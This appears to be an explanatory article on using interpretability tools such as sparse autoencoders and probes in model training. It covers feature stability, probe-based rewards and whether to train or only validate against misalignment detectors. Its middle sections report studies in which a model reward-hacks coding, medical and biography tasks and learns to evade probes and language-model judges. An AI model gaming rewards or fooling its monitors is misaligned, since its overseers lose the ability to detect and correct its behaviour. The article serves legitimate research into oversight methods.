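A built-in "lesion" concept that activates on a hospital marker would mislead anyone who trusted it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes can also mislead a developer, and most of the methods so far rely on one or the other. Either tool may be inaccurate from the start, or it may work well until the developer trains against it.

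### Whether two SAEs find the same features

An SAE begins training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If its features belong to the model, a different seed should lead to much the same ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari et al., 2026) cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs of Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared just 30% of their features.

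In their own experiment, Lim and colleagues trained top-k SAEs on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, with three seeds for each value of k. They called a feature stable if both of the other SAEs with the same k had a feature whose direction matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The stable share was 64% with 64 active features, 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. The 3% figure is weak evidence about ordinary SAEs, because this model's residual stream has only 512 dimensions, so 256 active features are hardly sparse. The other two figures may be slightly too high, because all the SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order.

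Training several SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so the researchers predicted stability from six simple statistics of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The most informative statistic was how close a feature's direction lies to those of its neighbours. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

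Two SAEs can both have a low reconstruction loss and still learn different features. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE of Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its features closely matched features in the reference.

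Some of the disagreement between SAEs may be about which axes to use. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and others in which the unstable features carried little information and lay in small subspaces that did recur from one seed to the next. Two SAEs could then describe the same subspace with different axes, much as two maps of a town can have grids at different angles. A developer who uses concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) to remove the whole subspace gets the same result with either SAE, because the projection is the same for any set of perpendicular axes that span it. The choice of axes does affect the result when a developer removes a single axis, or selects data by ranking examples by one feature at a colon.

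The other reply is that features can be useful without being unique. The SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well as the reference on several standard tests, including one of whether a single feature can identify a known concept. More data also did not consistently help on a test of removing spurious cues. It is therefore best to treat an SAE's features as one workable description of a model, and a developer should check with a second SAE before claiming that the model has a particular feature.

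### Comparisons with simpler tools

An SAE computes its features from the model's activations, so it cannot add information, and it loses whatever it fails to reconstruct. It can still help by putting the information in a form that a simple classifier can use. Whether it helps in practice depends a lot on what it is compared with.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives an example of how the choice of baseline affects results for SAEs. Classifying a text requires combining the activations at many tokens into a single set of numbers. Some positive results for SAEs came from comparisons with a classifier that saw only the raw activations at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) let the competing classifier combine raw activations from all the tokens, the SAEs' apparent advantage shrank.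 Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways. Google DeepMind also found in 2025 that simple linear probes did better than SAEs on a practical task.

SAEs have also performed worse than a simpler method at steering. One benchmark measures how well an intervention makes Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language while staying relevant. Steering with the difference between mean activations scored 84.5, and the SAE version of the same method scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap, but a developer steering towards a language would have little reason to train an SAE.

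In most cases where SAE features beat raw activations, nobody had labelled the concept in advance. This was true when models learned to predict GPT-2's features during pretraining, when CAFT removed planted cues, and when the transferability score forecast the effects of fine-tuning. None of these could have used a supervised probe. Where labels did exist, as in the tests on shifted ImageNet photographs, SAE features had mixed results.

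For the hospital classifier, a developer who already suspects the marker should therefore collect a few labelled scans and train a probe. If she doesn't know what the spurious cue might be, she can use an SAE to get a list of candidates to check.

### Readable features and useful features

People often choose an SAE because its features are easy to describe. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with such features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity.

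For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. For steering, a language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F).

An answer's score is the harmonic mean of its marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. A low mark greatly reduces the harmonic mean, so steering that produces the concept but ruins the answer scores badly.

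The rankings of the SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance agreed weakly, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54). It disappeared when the researchers kept only the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, although this selection greatly improved steering.

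This experiment shows that a developer should choose features for steering by testing their effects, and use the descriptions as a first filter at most. It compares whole SAEs, so a readable feature may still be better than an unreadable one in the same SAE. There is also reason to doubt the descriptions themselves, because Lamsiyah and colleagues report work in which SAEs of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, got overall interpretability scores similar to those of trained networks in several settings.

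Testing effects requires some care as well. If a researcher replaces the activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any drop in performance may come from that loss. The remedy is to add the error back:

h′ = ĥ′ + (h − ĥ),

where ĥ is the reconstruction before the edit and ĥ′ the reconstruction after it. If h is (3, 4), the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 3.5), and the edit sets the first number to 0, the model should receive (0, 4) and not (0, 3.5).

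### Whether an SAE still fits after training

A developer who trains an SAE on the original model will want to reuse it on the fine-tuned one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied one fixed SAE to a model at successive points in reinforcement learning and looked for features whose average strength rose with the reward. Most of these features respond to paragraph breaks, new lines, headings and the boundaries between reasoning steps. One paragraph-break feature had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. Comparisons of other trained models also suggested that a short run of reinforcement learning mainly makes the final answer easier for the grader to extract.

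That is useful because a developer should not expect a gain in layout to bring better reasoning in another subject. It is weaker evidence that the SAE still fits, because a fixed SAE, like those in Chopra's comparison of fine-tuned Gemma models, could have interpretable features for layout and still miss a new feature for reasoning. A developer can run a partial check with little compute by comparing the SAE's reconstruction loss on the original and fine-tuned models. If the loss has risen sharply, the SAE needs more training before she trusts it.

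### How training can spoil a detector

If a developer uses an accurate tool to penalise a behaviour during training, the training can change the behaviour itself, or it can change the model so that the tool no longer detects the behaviour.

A small formula shows when each is likely. Let a be how often the model misbehaves and d the share of those cases that the detector catches. Each case earns the model r, and each alarm costs it λ. Leaving out false alarms, the average reward from misbehaviour is

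a (r − λd).

With r = 1, λ = 2 and d = 0.9, each case of misbehaviour lowers the model's reward by 0.8 on average, so training reduces a. But as long as some misbehaviour remains, lowering d by a given amount also raises the reward, in proportion to λa, and once d is below 0.5, misbehaviour increases the average reward again. A larger penalty therefore discourages the behaviour more strongly but also increases the pressure to lower d. If the behaviour adds no reward in the first place (r = 0), it lowers the average reward whenever d is above 0, and the pressure to lower d ends once the behaviour stops.

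In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems, medical questions and biography writing, each with a loophole that rewarded cheating. They found that a model can learn to evade accurate probes and language-model judges. This is more common when the monitor has more influence on the reward, and it can happen even where cheating stays rare.

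A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. On the coding task, the researchers built artificial monitors that were correct except for random errors in 10% or 30% of cases. These matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both in preventing cheating and in preserving what the model learned. Because the errors were random, the model could not lower d by learning where they occurred. With the 90% accurate version, cheating would have earned the model about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25.

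Adding easier problems also reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. This fits the hospital example, in which a classifier readily stops using the marker because the lesion works just as well. For the medical questions and biographies, some of the researchers' improved monitors kept cheating as low as it was before training. Training against a monitor can therefore work, but a developer cannot tell from the monitor's test score whether it will.

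### How directly each method uses the tool

The danger depends on how the tool's output reaches the model's weights. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda distinguishes several uses of internals that critics tend to treat as one. The table orders his categories and the uses described in earlier sections from least to most direct.

| Use | Example | How the tool affects the weights |
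|---|---|---|
| Choosing a finished model | ablating the hospital marker | decides only which model the developer keeps |
| Choosing data | ranking examples by a feature | changes the examples before training starts |
| Removing or adding a fixed direction | CAFT, preventative steering | changes the computation, with no score to improve |
| Rewarding a probe's output | a probe for false claims | gives each answer a number |
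| Training through the tool | a penalty on reliance on a direction | gives the gradient for every activation the tool reads |

When a developer uses an interpretability tool to choose data, the tool is not part of the training loss, so training does not reward the model for evading it. Ablating a concept during training rewards evasion only if the concept would help the model fit the data, as with the pirate texts. When a probe's output is used as the reward, training finds what scores well by trial and error. Backpropagating through the probe instead provides a gradient that specifies how to change each activation to reduce the probe's detection score.

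Nanda expects a reward to be less damaging than a gradient for this reason, though he says nobody knows how much less. One reader expects the opposite, because a model that learns by trial and error might find solutions that fool many probes at once. Another comment points out that common reward models are already much like probes, since they apply a linear layer to a network's final activations, and that interpretability tools still work on models trained with them.

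Nanda worries most about training against a probe that the developer regularly retrains. A model trained against a fixed probe may still represent the concept in another direction, where a fresh probe can find it. If each fresh probe is also used in training, the model is pushed toward representing the concept in a way that no probe can read. Retraining the probe would probably make the method work better, as recomputing the background's direction did in Fel and colleagues' bird experiments. But it would be a serious problem if probes could no longer detect an assistant's tendency to deceive, though the same loss is harmless for the background in a bird classifier.

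### A probe as the source of reward

Goodfire's work on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact, is the most developed example of using a probe's output as a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model from Google, as follows.

1. The model answers questions that call for long factual texts. Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Pro picks out the factual claims and checks them with a web search.
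2. From Gemini's labels, the researchers train two probes on Gemma's activations. One finds the claims in a text, and the other estimates whether a claim is false.
3. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model reconsiders the claim in a separate context and decides to keep, retract or correct it.
4. Two further probes, which also learned from Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections. They read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text.
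5. The reward is the product of the probe's score and two marks from the original Gemma, for being legible and for staying on topic. Reinforcement learning then updates the model.

The main safeguard is that the probes read the frozen copy's activations. The model in training therefore can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations, and can affect the score only through the words it writes. The set-up resembles using a language model as a judge, with researchers reading the judge's opinion from its activations instead of its answer. When the researchers picked the best of 256 corrections, choosing by the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than choosing by the marks Gemma gave in words. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

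The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 13 came from the corrections, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, which made the model more careful in what it wrote next. The original model reduced hallucinations by about 31% when it had the same monitoring probes and left its corrections in the text, so roughly half of the 58% reduction needed no reinforcement learning.

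The 10 points are interesting for transfer because the model practised only on repairing claims, yet it also made fewer false claims in ordinary answers. Its answers contained almost as many claims as before (63.4 on average, compared with 63.6), so saying less does not explain the improvement. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point, while MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

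To check whether the reward probes still worked after training, Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run and tests only whether the probes still rank corrections well.

The monitoring probes never contributed to the reward. On the trained model, about 85% of their alarms were correct, and they caught 56% of the false claims. They had done very well on the earlier validation data, where Gemini had already marked out the claims. On the trained model, they also had to locate the claims. This harder task could explain the missed cases even if training did no damage.

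Prasad and colleagues conclude that the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probe, and they accept that this could change with more training. The formula above suggests another reason for caution. Nothing else in their reward favoured false claims, so r was close to zero. In the biography task of Wong and colleagues, a longer list of facts earned more reward even if some were false, so a frozen probe that remains reliable in Prasad and colleagues' setting may need much more protection there.

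Gemini also produces the final scores, using the same prompts and tools it used to label the probes' training data. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes learn the error and the evaluation repeats it. The researchers audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk. No other group seems to have repeated the experiment, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, so a replication with a different grader would be valuable.

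### Separate tools for training and testing

McGrath's plan, which Goodfire published, would use SAEs and methods that split up the weights during training, and keep separate tools for the test before release. Those tools are activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and agents with plenty of time to investigate. He is more hopeful about them because they do not depend on a concept having a single linear direction.

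The bird experiments offer some support, because a more powerful probe still detected the background when a linear one no longer could. Testing with a different kind of tool would therefore have caught what the training tool missed. It is hard to know in advance whether two tools will miss the same things, but researchers could find out by training a model against one tool and measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

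The distinction between training and testing holds even if the tool is imperfect. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) illustrates this with a search for a French speaker. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But if you advertise a large prize beforehand, people will look the phrase up, so a correct translation is then only weak evidence that someone speaks French.

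A developer who uses the tool only to select models can calculate what a pass is worth:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad ones).

Suppose half of a developer's hospital classifiers rely on the lesion, and her ablation test passes 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Passing then raises the chance that a classifier relies on the lesion from 50% to 90%. The test is much less useful when good models are rare. In a case MacDermott considers, only 1% of models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended, and these pass twice as often as the others. Passing then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to only about 2%. A developer in that position has to change how she trains her models, and a held-out test can only show that she still has a problem.

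*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that developers should decide separately for each tool whether to use it in training. Ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of good behaviour. Some of these are more useful in training and others are more useful for testing the result, because how well developers can measure the result depends on what they leave out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) also argues that training on an imperfect measure can help produce the behaviour it is meant to measure.

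Critics answer that the reserve must include a detector that developers have good reason to trust. Nanda replies that interpretability is a set of techniques, some of which could fail while others still work. Training might spoil linear probes but leave non-linear ones intact, or spoil only the probes for one concept. Both sides could accept the experiment above, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the method in a frontier model.

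### Keeping the readable part out of reach

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, agrees with the critics about today's language models. Byrnes thinks that training them directly on what an interpretability tool reports is almost certainly a very bad idea. He defends a different design, which he takes from the human brain.

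People feel distress when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is out of sight. On Byrnes's account, the brain's reward system must therefore respond to beliefs, which makes it a kind of interpretability tool inside the training loop. He thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, and uses prediction errors to update beliefs and rewards to update desires. The reward system reads beliefs but cannot directly change them, so it does not create a gradient that makes its readings false.

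Byrnes later corrected part of this argument. If a deceptive plan that raises no alarm already exists among the beliefs, or appears by chance, the reward can still strengthen the desire to carry it out. The separation only stops the reward from directly creating such a plan. He also notes that human compassion often fails in practice, and he presents the design as worth studying but doesn't promise that it will work.

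A commenter asked whether the brain's method is robust because people need an accurate picture of each other for many other purposes. Byrnes replied that the picture can stay accurate while its link to the reward weakens. A model could likewise keep a good representation that the tool no longer reads.

The main obstacle is that language models do not keep beliefs and desires in separate weights. Another comment suggests gradient routing, which sends chosen updates to chosen parameters, so that rewards from an interpretability tool would change only the parameters for desires. It is unclear whether such parameters exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model less capable.

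Retraining only the last layer of an image classifier is a simple version of the same separation. No amount of training that layer against a marker probe on the frozen layers below it changes the probe's readings. This again works only if the frozen layers already supply a usable lesion feature.
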